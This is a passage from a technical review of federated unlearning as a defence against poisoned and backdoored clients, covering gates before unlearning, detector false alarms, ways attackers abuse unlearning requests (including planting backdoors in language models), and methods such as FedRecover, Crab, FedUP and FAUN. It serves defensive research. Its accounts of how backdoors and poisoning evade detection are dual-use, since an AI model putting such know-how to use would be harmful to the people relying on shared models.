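Nobody can measure $M$ precisely for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so the formula can't settle close cases. It is more useful for checking whether a decision depends on the guesses. At $p = 32\%$, unlearning looks right in some rows of the table and wrong in others. At 81%, it looks right in every row except the one where the burden of unlearning equals the damage.

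### What a second test adds

One more independent test of the same quality is enough to raise the probability from 32% to 81%. The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any test, the odds of corruption are 5 to 95. A flag is nine times as likely for a corrupted client (90%) as for an honest one (10%), so each flag multiplies the odds by nine:

- One flag gives 45 to 95, or 32%.
- Two flags give 405 to 95, or 81%.
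- One flag followed by a clean result gives 5 to 95 again, or 5%.

With the costs above, the expected cost is 32.1 if the operator leaves a once-flagged client alone and 26.8 if the operator unlearns it immediately. It falls to 11.0 if the operator tests the client again and unlearns it only after a second flag. The extra test therefore lowers the expected cost by almost 16 units compared with immediate unlearning, which is not much less than the 20 units that unlearning costs.

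These figures assume that an honest client that fails one test is no more likely than other honest clients to fail the other. This is usually false when both scores are computed from the same updates. In the two-parameter example, the honest client with rare data had both the worst Krum score and the lowest cosine similarity, because its data made its update point in an unusual direction.

Suppose that, among clients already flagged by one score, the other score flags 70% of the honest ones and 95% of the corrupted ones. The second flag multiplies the odds of corruption by only $0.95/0.70 = 1.36$, raising the probability from 32% to 39%. If the two scores always agree, the probability stays at 32%. Repeating the same test in the next round has a similar problem, because a client with unusual data still has that data.

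An operator can use attack-free rounds to check for this dependence. If two scores each flag 10% of honest clients and their errors are independent, their flags should overlap on about 1% of honest clients. If they overlap on 7%, the second score adds as little as in the calculation above.

Better evidence comes from outside the updates. For the clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes, a specialist could relabel fifty of its scans, or the operator could ask the clinic whether its software changed recently. Testing the client's model on held-out examples is less independent because the model comes from the same update, but it measures the model's mistakes rather than how unusual its parameters are.

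### A gate before unlearning

A gate is a rule for deciding whether the evidence justifies unlearning. The gate proposed below combines an anomaly score, a divergence metric and the audit log with human review and appeals. Researchers have tested many of the parts separately, including detectors, logs and automatic exclusion, but nobody in this literature appears to have tested the full combination.

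The anomaly score must put the probability that the client is corrupted above the threshold for unlearning. The operator should calculate that probability using a realistic share of corrupted clients and false alarm rates measured on attack-free rounds. The score is weaker evidence of corruption if the detector has often flagged similar honest clients.

**The divergence metric** has to show that the client changed how the model behaves. The server makes a trial copy of the global model, removes the client's influence from the copy, and compares the two models on held-out inputs. One suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

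$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is the current model's predicted probabilities, $Q$ is the trial copy's, and $n$ is the number of inputs. Suppose the current model gives the clinic's wrong code for a scan a probability of 0.7 and the right code 0.3, while the copy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then $D$ is 1.03 for this scan. If the two models agreed exactly, $D$ would be zero, and these inputs would give little reason to unlearn.

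A helpful client can also cause a large divergence. If an honest hospital's data taught the model to recognize a rare disease, the current model might give the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the copy only 0.1. $D$ is again 1.03, but unlearning would make the prediction worse. Reviewers therefore need both models' accuracy on each class as well as $D$.

The removal can be tried on a copy first. For example, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes two designs, DT-FU and UaaS-SFL, that validate deletions in a controlled environment before merging them into the main system. A trial that looks good may still miss a backdoor, because the held-out inputs will not contain the trigger.

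**The audit log** has to show which of the client's updates entered the model, and that nobody has changed the records. The first requirement is easy to get wrong. Liu and Papadimitratos' server discards a round's new model if a validation test shows that the attack's effect has grown too much. But their published pseudocode adds the round's updates to the accepted clients' running sums before this test. Unlearning one of those clients later would therefore also subtract updates from discarded rounds, which never affected the model.

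While the operator gathers this evidence, the client stays in quarantine. The operator should tell the client that it is under review, which rounds and classes raised the suspicion, and how long it has to respond. The operator need not reveal the exact cut-off, because knowing it would help an attacker stay just below it.

Someone who did not build the detector and someone who understands the data should decide together. In a federation of hospitals, they could be a security specialist and a clinician from an institution that doesn't compete with the flagged hospital. They should see scores and test results, but normally not the stored updates. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* warns that malicious verifiers could use some verification tests to extract sensitive information or tamper with the model.

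In a federation of a million phones, server operators can't review each client individually. They could use software to monitor, skip and quarantine clients automatically, have people review samples of its decisions, and reserve unlearning for groups of clients linked to a confirmed failure.

The reviewers' record should include:

- the client's identity or pseudonym and the rounds involved
- each score, its cut-off and the version of the detector
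- the assumed values of $p$, $M$, $F$ and $U$
- the divergence and the accuracy on each class
- the decision, the reasons for it and the names of the reviewers
- hashes of the global model before and after any change

The survey also mentions two systems, BlockFUL and BC-MU, that record deletions and model history on a ledger. This makes the record hard to alter secretly, but it doesn't improve the reviewers' reasons for their decisions.

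An appeal should include new evidence that the reviewers can check, because an attacker can also appeal with a plausible explanation. An honest hospital could explain that it treats a rare condition and have an outside specialist confirm a sample of its labels. The clinic would probably discover its swapped codes at this stage, correct them and return with a low weight while the server tests it again.

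Clients that stay in the federation may also object to unlearning. In *Jellyfish* (2026), an unlearning method, every client tests the new model on its own remaining data and can start a repair if performance has dropped significantly. The server then sends the repaired model to all clients. To avoid unnecessary or conflicting repairs, the method sets a threshold for the drop in global accuracy. This threshold could block legitimate complaints from a small group, because a drop in that group's accuracy barely changes global accuracy. An operator could set separate thresholds for individual classes or groups.

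To make unlearning reversible, the server has to save a copy of the model just before unlearning, which takes 40 MB for the ten-million-parameter model. If the appeal succeeds before training resumes, the operator restores that copy. After 50 more rounds, restoring it would discard everything the model has learned since, so it may be better to readmit the client and let the model relearn from its data. The operator should not delete the client's records until the appeal period ends. If the client has asked for erasure, though, keeping the old model conflicts with that request.

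### Systems that trigger recovery automatically

Some systems go from detection to unlearning without a separate check. *FedTrident* gives each vehicle a rating between 0 and 1, starting at 0.80. The rating rises by 0.05 for each accepted update. It falls by 0.15 for a flagged update, by another 0.30 if the next one is also flagged, and by another 0.45 for a third in a row. When the rating reaches zero, the server blacklists the vehicle and subtracts its past updates from the model. The published algorithm has no step for readmitting it.

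Three flags in a row are enough to expel a new client. If flags were independent, an honest client with a 10% chance of a flag in each round would have a 0.1% chance of being expelled after three rounds. With a 69% chance of a flag, the rate at which FedMAST rejected honest updates from its five most affected groups, it would have a 33% chance. A client flagged once in every four rounds keeps its rating indefinitely, whether it is honest or corrupted, because three rounds without a flag offset one with a flag.

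Liu and Papadimitratos argue that the rating prevents occasional detection errors from excluding clients prematurely, which is true for random errors. However, their detector divides the updates into two groups every round and treats the denser group as poisoned. It would therefore normally flag some clients even if all of them were honest, and the rating could eventually lead to their expulsion. The attack-free runs in their main comparison use plain averaging, so they do not show how often this happens.

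In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) trigger recovery after a window of ten rounds. Their detector works like FLDetector but estimates curvature separately for each client. If it finds a suspect group, the server excludes those clients, marks the window as compromised, and rebuilds the model for that window from saved history.

Automatic recovery is fast, which helps when the damage is severe. Shaaban and colleagues report that recovery raised accuracy from about 9% to 90%, with at most a twentieth of the computation needed for retraining. An operator whose model has collapsed therefore has good reason to recover it before anyone reviews the case. But automatic recovery also acts on false alarms. If the server wrongly found a suspect group in 5% of attack-free ten-round windows, a run of 200 rounds would have a 64% chance of at least one unnecessary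 recovery. Rebuilding ten rounds is a modest loss, but permanently excluding honest clients is a larger one. The server could instead rebuild the model immediately and quarantine the suspects until somebody has reviewed them.

Other methods leave the decision to an earlier step. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) starts from a list of detected malicious clients and works against the average direction of their recent updates. It assumes that malicious clients consistently push the model in a harmful direction. An honest client with data from a rare class also pushes consistently in one direction, so if it is listed by mistake, the server could train the model to forget that class.

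### When somebody abuses the trigger

Automatic unlearning gives attackers a reason to provoke false alarms. If an attacker can make an honest client look corrupted, the server will remove that client and erase its contribution from the model. Enough wrong removals can also defeat other defences that assume an honest majority. If 30 of 100 clients are corrupted, wrongly removing 40 honest ones leaves 30 of each.

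*FedMUA* (2025) reports that a client can also misuse unlearning requests to damage the shared model, and that existing federated unlearning systems are not robust against this. Its defence reduces the effect of unusually large updates in the early rounds. This may help against the attack studied in the paper, but it can also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data.

Similar problems occur with language models. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes unlearning requests as security-critical when users supply the data to be forgotten. It cites evidence that malicious requests can plant backdoors and that checking the submitted data may not reveal them. It proposes accepting only a short identifier, such as a name, and letting the service provider work out what to remove. A federated server could likewise rely on its own record of a client's updates instead of material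 the client submits when it leaves.

The server also has to check who is making a request. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* found that a malicious participant may be able to recover a deleted summary and put it back, undoing the removal. Clients should therefore sign their requests, and the server should let them add or remove only their own contributions.

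Even when a removal is justified, attackers the detector missed can exploit it. Wang and colleagues showed that malicious clients who take part in unlearning can keep the resulting model poisoned. The operator should therefore re-examine the retained clients before starting, especially those with scores just below the cut-off.

Operators can also abuse the process, for example by expelling a competitor on a vague suspicion. They can also fail to remove a client that wants to leave. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* considers a server that falsely claims to have completed the unlearning, perhaps to save computation or protect the model's accuracy. A client that leaves voluntarily should not have to meet the 27% threshold or prove that its data are bad. The server should still verify the request and test its effect on a copy of the model,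 but it should not use these checks to delay the removal.

When clients are removed on suspicion, capping how many the software can exclude without human approval would limit the damage from an error or a manipulated score. With a cap of 2% per month, a faulty detector could remove two of 100 clients before someone checked it. Human reviewers should also compare the suspected clients. If eight of them hold most of the examples of one rare class, the detector may just be reacting to that class.

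## Removing a client's influence from the model

The goal of unlearning is to produce the model that the retained clients would have trained on their own. Some methods rebuild the training history without the removed client. Others damage the parts of the current model that the client seems to have shaped, then have the retained clients repair the model through further training.

### Retraining from scratch

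Retraining without the flagged clients needs no stored updates or clean data, but the retained clients must repeat their share of every round. Jiang and colleagues list retraining as needing as much storage as a full log of updates, which seems to be a mistake.

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) tested federations of 5 to 20 clients, which needed 19 to 75 rounds to retrain an image classifier. A handful of hospitals could probably manage that. Wang and colleagues trained their MNIST model for 2,000 rounds. If retraining took that long, a phone that joins 4% of rounds would have to train about 80 more times. Nobody can safely use the poisoned model until retraining finishes, so slow retraining also means a long outage.

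### Subtracting a client's updates

The obvious shortcut is to subtract what the client contributed. In a single round this works exactly. Suppose five clients send updates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, so the average is 2. The last client's share of the average is 6/5, and subtracting it leaves 0.8. That is still too low, because the server divided the four honest updates by five instead of four. Multiplying by 5/4 gives 1, the correct average. For $M$ clients with average update $\bar\Delta$, the average without client $a$ is

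$$\frac{M}{M-1}\left(\bar\Delta - \frac{\Delta^a}{M}\right)$$

After the first round, the honest clients train from a model that contains the corrupted update, which changes their own updates. To continue the example, suppose the parameter starts at 0 and a value of 2 best fits the honest clients' data. Each honest update covers half of the remaining distance, so the first honest update is 1. The corrupted client sends an update of 6 every round.

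| Round | Each honest update | Poisoned model | Retrained model | Poisoned model after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 3.92 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.96 | 4.35 | 1.88 | −0.56 |

The last column applies the exact correction to every round. The result is still wrong from round 2 on, because the attack caused the honest clients' updates to pull the parameter back down, and subtracting the attack leaves that pull in place. The poisoned model eventually settles at 5, where each honest client sends −1.5 every round, so each further round moves the result of subtraction another 1.5 away from the right answer.

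To replay stored updates, the server starts again from the initial model and applies only the retained clients' updates, round by round, with no further client training. With plain averaging and the same clients in every round, this is arithmetically identical to the exact subtraction in the table.

The MNIST model that Wang and colleagues rebuilt this way misclassified 85% to 90% of the digits, compared with 5% to 7% for retraining. Its error rate was similar under plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean. Its attack success rate after a backdoor attack was 0.00, but this means little because the model misclassified most digits.

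### Subtraction in practice

Liu and Papadimitratos write out the full correction for FedTrident, their defence for vehicles that classify road surfaces. If the server removes client $a$ after round $T$, the corrected model is

$$w' = w_0 + \frac{M}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^a + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the combined update in round $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for the change in the other clients' updates if $a$ had never taken part. In the table above, the $\varepsilon$ terms add up to 0 after round 1 and to 2.4 after round 4. FedTrident drops them, along with the factor $M/(M-1)$, and simply subtracts the client's share from the current model. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that the factor is close to 1 when many clients take part and that the $\varepsilon$ terms are small if the server removes the client early.

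Both arguments are reasonable when the server removes one client, because with 20 vehicles in a round the factor is only 1.05. The factor grows as the server removes more clients, and reaches $20/14 = 1.43$ for six of the 20. The derivation divides the client's sum by the average number of accepted updates, but the published pseudocode divides it by the number of participants. If the detector rejects six of 20 updates in each round, the pseudocode removes only 70% of what the client contributed.

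Liu and Papadimitratos report that FedTrident as a whole, which also filters updates and excludes repeat offenders, performed about as well as training without attackers. Training lasted only 60 rounds, each vehicle joined about a fifth of them, and the honest vehicles could keep training after each subtraction, so the errors had little time to build up. The result does not show that subtraction would work on a finished model after hundreds of rounds.

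In FAST, as Romandini and colleagues describe it, the server stores every client's updates and subtracts the malicious clients' contributions step by step. To try to detect when subtraction starts to harm the model, it measures accuracy after each step and continues only if accuracy has improved. It stops after a set number of attempts and then trains the model on a small dataset of its own to recover lost accuracy.

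This stopping rule suits attacks that visibly lower accuracy. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary inputs, so removing it may not improve measured accuracy, and the server could stop while the backdoor is still there.

Another repair is knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The server subtracts the malicious clients' updates, which removes the backdoor but damages the model. It then trains the damaged model to match the old model's predictions on some data. This training needs neither labels nor help from the clients. If the data contain no triggers, the old model's predictions are mostly sound and the backdoor does not come back.

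The same procedure would fail for the clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes, because the old model makes that clinic's mistake on ordinary scans. If the old model gives the wrong code a probability of 0.7, distillation trains the repaired model towards 0.7 as well, which brings back the error that subtraction removed.

### FedRecover: estimating what clients would have sent

Replay fails because the stored updates belong to the wrong models. FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, adjusts each stored update for the difference between the two. The server needs every global model and every client update from the original training. It starts from the initial model and goes through the rounds again. In each one it estimates what a retained client would send if it trained on the recovered model $w_t$ instead of the original one $\tilde w_t$:

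$$\hat g_i^t = \tilde g_i^t + H_i^t\,(w_t - \tilde w_t)$$

Here $\tilde g_i^t$ is the client's stored gradient and $H_i^t$ is the curvature of its loss between the two models. FedRecover uses this prediction in place of gradients the clients would otherwise compute. FLDetector uses a similar prediction to score clients.

In the example, an honest client's gradient is $w - 2$, the curvature is 1 and the step size is 0.5. In round 2, the original model was at 2, so the client's stored gradient is 0. The recovered model is at 1, so the estimated gradient is $0 + 1 \times (1 - 2) = -1$. The update moves the model to $1 - 0.5 \times (-1) = 1.5$, which is where retraining would put it. Rounds 3 and 4 also match retraining.

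The estimates are exact here because the curvature is constant and known. If the server used a curvature of 0.8 instead, the recovered model would reach only 1.52 after round 4, compared with 1.88 for retraining. In a neural network, the curvature varies with the model's parameters and is too large for the server to store. For the ten-million-parameter model in the earlier example, it would be a matrix with $10^{14}$ entries per client.

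FedRecover instead uses L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates the effect of curvature from a few past observations. Each observation pairs the difference between two models with the resulting difference in a client's gradients. For example, if a client sends a gradient of −1 for the recovered model at 1, and its stored gradient at 2 was 0, the server can infer that the gradient rises by 1 when the model moves from 1 to 2. With $s$ pairs, the server solves a system of only $2s$ equations for each client in each round.

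The pairs require real updates, so the server has to ask the retained clients for some. Cao and colleagues do this at four points:

1. **Warm-up:** the clients send exact updates in the first rounds, which gives the server its first pairs.
2. **Periodic correction:** they send exact updates again at regular intervals, so that errors do not build up.
3. **Abnormality fixing:** if an estimate looks abnormal, the server asks that client for the exact update.
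4. **Final tuning:** the clients send exact updates in the last rounds.

In the example with the wrong curvature, a single exact update in round 5 would move the model from 1.52 to 1.76.

With $T_w$ warm-up rounds, $T_f$ rounds of final tuning and a correction every $T_c$ rounds, each client computes about

$$T_w + T_f + \left\lfloor\frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c}\right\rfloor$$

exact updates, plus any for abnormality fixing. For 200 rounds with 20 warm-up rounds, ten rounds of final tuning and a correction every 20 rounds, this is 38, or 19% of the work of retraining.

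Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model is close or identical to the retrained one under some assumptions, and report that it was accurate on four datasets. Wang and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST as the baseline for their own method, UnlearnGuard. Recovery from the Trim attack gave these error rates when nobody attacked the recovery itself:

| Rule for combining updates | Retraining | FedRecover | Replay |
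|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Median | 7% | 11% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 15% | 90% |

Together, the curvature correction and the exact updates turn a useless model into a good one. With the trimmed mean, the gap between this model and a retrained one is still large, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it.

FedRecover reduces the clients' computation but increases the server's. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, one round of FedRecover on CIFAR-10 took 15.1 seconds, compared with 12.1 for a round of retraining. They also report that its loss often jumped to extreme values. The method may still suit a federation of phones, because adding server capacity is easier than recharging phones. For a few hospitals with good hardware, it could be slower than retraining.

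### Crab: a shorter history and a later starting point

FedEraser, an earlier method, stores updates only at intervals and asks the retained clients for new ones. The server takes the direction of the new update and the length of the stored one:

$$\tilde U_i = \|U_i^{\text{stored}}\|\,\frac{\hat U_i}{\|\hat U_i\|}$$

If a client's stored update had length 1 and the client now sends (0.3, 0.4), the server rescales it to length 1 and uses (0.6, 0.8). The corrupted client no longer influences the update's direction but still influences its length. The honest updates in the example had lengths 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.96. Combining those lengths with the right directions gives models of 1, 1, 1.6 and 2.56, so the model stalls in round 2 and overshoots in round 4.

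Crab, by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same calibration and reduces the number of rounds in two ways. During training, the server chooses what to store:

1. It divides training into windows, each of which ends when the loss has fallen by 10%.
2. In each window, it keeps the 60% of rounds in which the global model's predictions changed most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. In each of those rounds, it keeps the updates of the 70% of clients whose direction was closest to the combined update.

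This stores $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the full log. Jiang and colleagues define the loss and the divergence over all the clients' training data, which the server does not have, so an operator would need a test set on the server or reports from the clients to estimate them.

The third step also discards the updates of honest clients with unusual data, because those updates differ most in direction from the average. During recovery, the server can calibrate only the updates it has stored, so the honest clients whose updates were discarded have less influence on the recovered model than they would have on a retrained one.

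After detection, the server looks for a stored model that the corrupted clients had not yet affected much. It measures their influence in each round by how far their stored updates shifted the result. It then compares their running total with 30% of the honest clients' running total. Suppose the corrupted clients' influence is 1, 1, 2 and 3 in four stored rounds, and the honest clients' is 10, 4, 3 and 2. The corrupted totals are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the limits are 3, 4.2, 5.1 and 5.7. The server returns to the third model, because the corrupted total exceeds the limit in the fourth round. The retained clients then train through the remaining stored rounds.

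If the server never stored a corrupted client's updates, that client gets an influence of zero. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the client hardly mattered. This conclusion seems too optimistic for a backdoor, which may depend on changes to a few parameters in an update that otherwise points away from the average.

In experiments with 20 clients and 40 rounds, the server usually returned to round 5, 6 or 7 when few clients were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. The later starting point therefore saved only a few rounds, less than skipping 40% of the rounds did.

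When half the clients planted a backdoor on MNIST, the poisoned model's accuracy was 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, while retraining reached 93.3%. On CIFAR-10, the recovered model reached 46.6% accuracy. Attack success rates fell to about 10%, which Jiang and colleagues regard as harmless because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. When the server kept only 30% of the rounds, the attack success rate was close to 15%.

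#### What Crab's guarantee covers

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model $\tilde M_r$ after $r$ rounds and a retrained model $M_\tau$ after $\tau$ rounds:

$$\|\tilde M_r - M_\tau\| \le \sqrt{\eta\left[(F(\tilde M_0)-F(M^*))(r+\tau) + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\left(r\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\check\sigma_i^2+\tau\right)\right]}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ the loss, $\tilde M_0$ the starting model and $M^*$ the best possible model. $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, $L$ bounds how fast they change, and $\check\sigma_i$ measures how much the calibration rescales the updates in round $i$.

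The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. In the proof, the retrained model starts from $\tilde M_0$, the stored model to which Crab returned, rather than from an untouched initial model. Both models therefore contain any influence the corrupted clients had before that point, and the bound does not show whether Crab removed it.

The experiments are better evidence for Crab than the theorem is. The proof bounds how far each of the two models can move from their common starting point, then adds the two bounds. Almost any method that takes steps of limited size would satisfy a bound of this kind, and the bound grows with the number of rounds. The printed bound also seems too small, because the last step of the proof treats $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$ as $\sqrt{a+b}$ and replaces $\tau^2$ with $\tau$.

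### FedUP: pruning the disputed weights

FedUP does not reconstruct the past. It sets some of the model's weights to zero and has the retained clients train them again. The server needs only the client models from the last round and the global model from the round before:

1. It averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. For each weight $j$, it computes the score $(\bar w_j^{\text{mal}} - \bar w_j^{\text{hon}})^2 \times w_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight in the previous global model. A high score means that the two groups disagree about a weight that matters to the model.
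3. In each fully connected or convolutional layer, it picks the weights with the highest scores and sets them to zero in the honest average.
4. The retained clients train the pruned model for a few rounds.

The published algorithm multiplies by the signed weight $w_j$. If the two groups differ by 0.5 on a weight of 0.5, the score is 0.125, but the same difference on a weight of −0.5 gives −0.125 and puts that weight at the bottom of the list. The text refers to weights with a high magnitude, so an implementation should multiply by $|w_j|$ instead.

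The share of weights to prune depends on how alike the clients' data are. When they are similar, malicious updates stand out and the model recovers quickly, so the server can prune more. Romandini and colleagues suggest

$$P = 0.14\,z^5 + 0.01$$

where $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the clients' final layers are. In their tests, $z$ was 0.78 for uneven data, which gives 5%. For evenly distributed data it was 0.98, which gives about 14%, although the paper states 10%.

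In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, with 5 to 20 clients and 30% to 45% of them malicious, the poisoned model gave the attackers' label to 73% to 93% of the backdoored images. FedUP cut this to 2% to 5%, compared with 1% to 4% for retraining. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, while retraining took 23 to 56.

Choosing which weights to prune seems to matter. The same tests include NoT, which reverses the sign of every weight in the first layer. It also removed the backdoor, but the model then needed 5 to 20 rounds to recover and sometimes stayed less accurate than before.

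The experiments make FedUP look easier to use than it would be. The tables report the best pruning share for each setting, and finding it requires the malicious clients' data. The paper also claims that recovery takes at most $P$ times the number of retraining rounds, rounded up. In the test with 20 clients, six of them flipping labels in uneven CIFAR-10 data, that limit is three rounds (3% of 75, rounded up), but recovery took four.

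FedUP's reliance on the last round is a more serious problem. Romandini and colleagues remove the clients in a round when those clients are attacking. If an attacker planted a backdoor in round 50 and behaved honestly afterwards, its model in round 200 would look like everyone else's, and the server would prune the wrong weights. The same problem arises if the attacker does not take part in the last round, which is the usual case for phones. FedUP therefore suits a detector that detects clients while they are attacking, but not a backdoor that someone traces months after deployment.

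To stop attackers from triggering unlearning repeatedly, the server waits a minimum number of rounds, for example ten, before unlearning again. It then prunes once for all the clients detected in that time.

### FAUN: pushing against the attack

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* proposes FAUN, which keeps the trained model and moves it away from where the malicious clients were pushing it. The server needs a small clean dataset and the malicious clients' updates from the last ten rounds. Because those clients are not identified until detection, in practice the server has to store the last ten rounds of updates from every client.

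1. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates into one typical update $\bar g^i$.
2. It searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes this update as harmful as possible, meaning that it raises the loss on the clean dataset most. The search takes 30 steps, and the length of $\delta$ cannot exceed 1.
3. It averages the resulting updates over the malicious clients into a single update $\bar g^*$.
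4. For ten rounds, the server combines the retained clients' ordinary training with a step against $\bar g^*$.
5. The retained clients continue with ordinary training. The whole process takes 50 rounds, where the original training took 200.

The clean dataset contains no triggers, so step 2 detects changes that harm ordinary accuracy. The typical update from step 1 and the later training probably contribute most to removing a backdoor.

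The formula for step 4 seems to have the wrong sign. The paper treats updates as gradients, so the server applies an update $g$ by moving the model in the direction $-g$. A malicious client's gradient of −3 therefore pushes the parameter up, and the printed rule, which subtracts $\bar g^*$, pushes it up again. The code probably does the opposite, since the results are good, but anyone who implements FAUN from the paper should check the sign.

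On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy after a Trim attack from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. It cut a backdoor's attack success rate from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% for retraining. On AG News, a four-category news dataset, the rate fell from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% for retraining. On MNIST, two rounds of pushing were enough to bring the attack success rate below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%.

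Like FedUP, FAUN depends on the attacker having misbehaved recently. If the attacker stopped before the window began, the server would have only ten harmless updates to work against.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the server has to keep | Clean data on the server | Work for the retained clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing | No | Every round again |
| Replay | All updates | No | None |
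| Subtraction in FedTrident | One sum per client | Optional, for validation | Training continues as usual |
| FAST | All updates | Yes | None |
| Subtraction with distillation | Past updates | Yes, without labels | None |
| FedRecover | All updates and global models | No | Exact updates in some rounds |
| Crab | About 42% of the updates | To choose what to store | About half of the rounds |
| FedUP | The last round | No | One to four rounds in tests |
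| FAUN | The last ten rounds | Yes | 50 rounds in tests |

The choice of method depends first on when the attack is discovered. If the detector catches it in progress, a window of recent rounds is enough, and FedUP or FAUN is probably the quickest remedy. If someone discovers a backdoor in a finished model, the last few rounds may hold no trace of it, so the remaining options are retraining or a method that uses a longer history of rounds.

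Clean data is easier to get in some fields than in others. A hospital federation may have a public set of scans, but a keyboard app cannot easily collect what people type. The retained clients may not be able to help either, since phones may have gone offline for good. FAST, distillation and subtraction can proceed without them.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* compares five methods on MNIST, with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and evenly distributed data:

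| Method | Accuracy after Trim attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate | Seconds (Trim, backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124, 124 |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 376, 338 |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490, 490 |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 790, 744 |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406, 406 |

Retraining was faster and more accurate than both FedEraser and FedRecover in this test, and Crab took only 7% to 17% less time than retraining. These measurements come from a competitor, which ran the rival methods with their default settings on an easy dataset. The times also come from a simulation, so they probably count server and client work equally, which hides FedRecover's main advantage. Even so, an operator who is able to retrain has reason to check how much an approximate method would save.

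### When the list of corrupted clients is wrong

Nearly all of these methods take the list of corrupted clients as given. If the list misses one, the damage returns, as it does with retraining. FedRecover builds estimates from that client's poisoned updates, and FedUP includes that client's model in the average of supposedly honest models that it uses as a reference for normal weights.

The harm from mistakenly removing an honest client depends on the method. Retraining and FedRecover aim to produce a model trained without the client's data, so the federation loses anything the model could learn only from that client, such as a rare class. The server can reverse the decision by running a second full recovery with the client included.

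Under Crab, removing an honest client by mistake also makes recovery longer. The server counts that client's updates as harmful influence instead of honest influence, so it rolls the model back further and the remaining clients repeat more rounds.

Subtracting an honest client's contribution can leave the model worse than if that client had never joined. Suppose five honest clients together move a parameter from 0 to its best value of 2, each contributing 0.4. Subtracting one client's contribution without multiplying the remainder by 5/4 leaves 1.6, although the other four would have reached 2. With 20 clients, the result would be 1.9. A few rounds of ordinary training would repair this error but would not restore a lost rare class.

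Distillation is probably the method that does the least harm when an honest client is removed by mistake. The old model retains what it learned from that client, and distillation transfers it to the new model if the server's data include similar examples. Distillation would also restore the clinic's swapped codes, because the procedure doesn't distinguish between what the old model learned from honest clients and what it learned from corrupted ones.

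In these papers, only Romandini and colleagues measure the effect of removing an honest client by mistake. In four tests on CIFAR-10 with 10 or 20 clients, they pruned an honest client as if it were malicious. Accuracy on the common test set fell by no more than two percentage points and recovered in two to five rounds. Accuracy on the removed client's own data fell from 87–99% to 80–86%, which was still higher than accuracy on the test set.

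They conclude that removing an honest client by mistake does limited, recoverable harm, because its weights lie close to those of the other honest clients and pruning removes little that matters. This holds for typical clients, but the detector is more likely to flag unusual ones, whose weights differ most from the average. They tested on moderately uneven data and did not report accuracy for each class, so the results do not show the effect of removing a client that has the only examples of a class.

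FAUN could do the most harm to the contribution of an honest client that is the only one with data for a class. It would push the model away from what the model learned from that client, and the retained clients could not restore a class they have no data for. The paper tests FAUN only on clients that were actually malicious.

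## Checking that the corruption is gone

Unlearning removes only the clients the operator has flagged. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and the detector catches 18, the other two stay in the federation and help train the repaired model. Whether two are enough to bring the damage back depends on the kind of corruption. Most of the evidence comes from centralised training, where researchers count corrupted examples instead of corrupted clients.

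### When the operator knows only part of the bad data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied partial identification, where a developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. If $S_m$ is the set of all corrupted examples and $S_f$ is the part that the developer has found, the identified share is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

They corrupted image classifiers in two ways:

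- For a backdoor, they put a small white patch in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class zero.
- For the interclass confusion test, they picked two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave half of the images in each class the other class's label. The clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes makes the same kind of error.

They corrupted 1% of the training images (10% for cats and dogs) and gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images. Then they measured accuracy on images with the patch or images from the two confused classes.

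Retraining without the known bad images did not remove the backdoor, even when the developer knew 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, the bad images made up 1% of the data, or 500 images, so the 100 left among about 49,600 were enough to plant the backdoor again. On the confusion test, retraining worked steadily better as the developer found more of the bad images.

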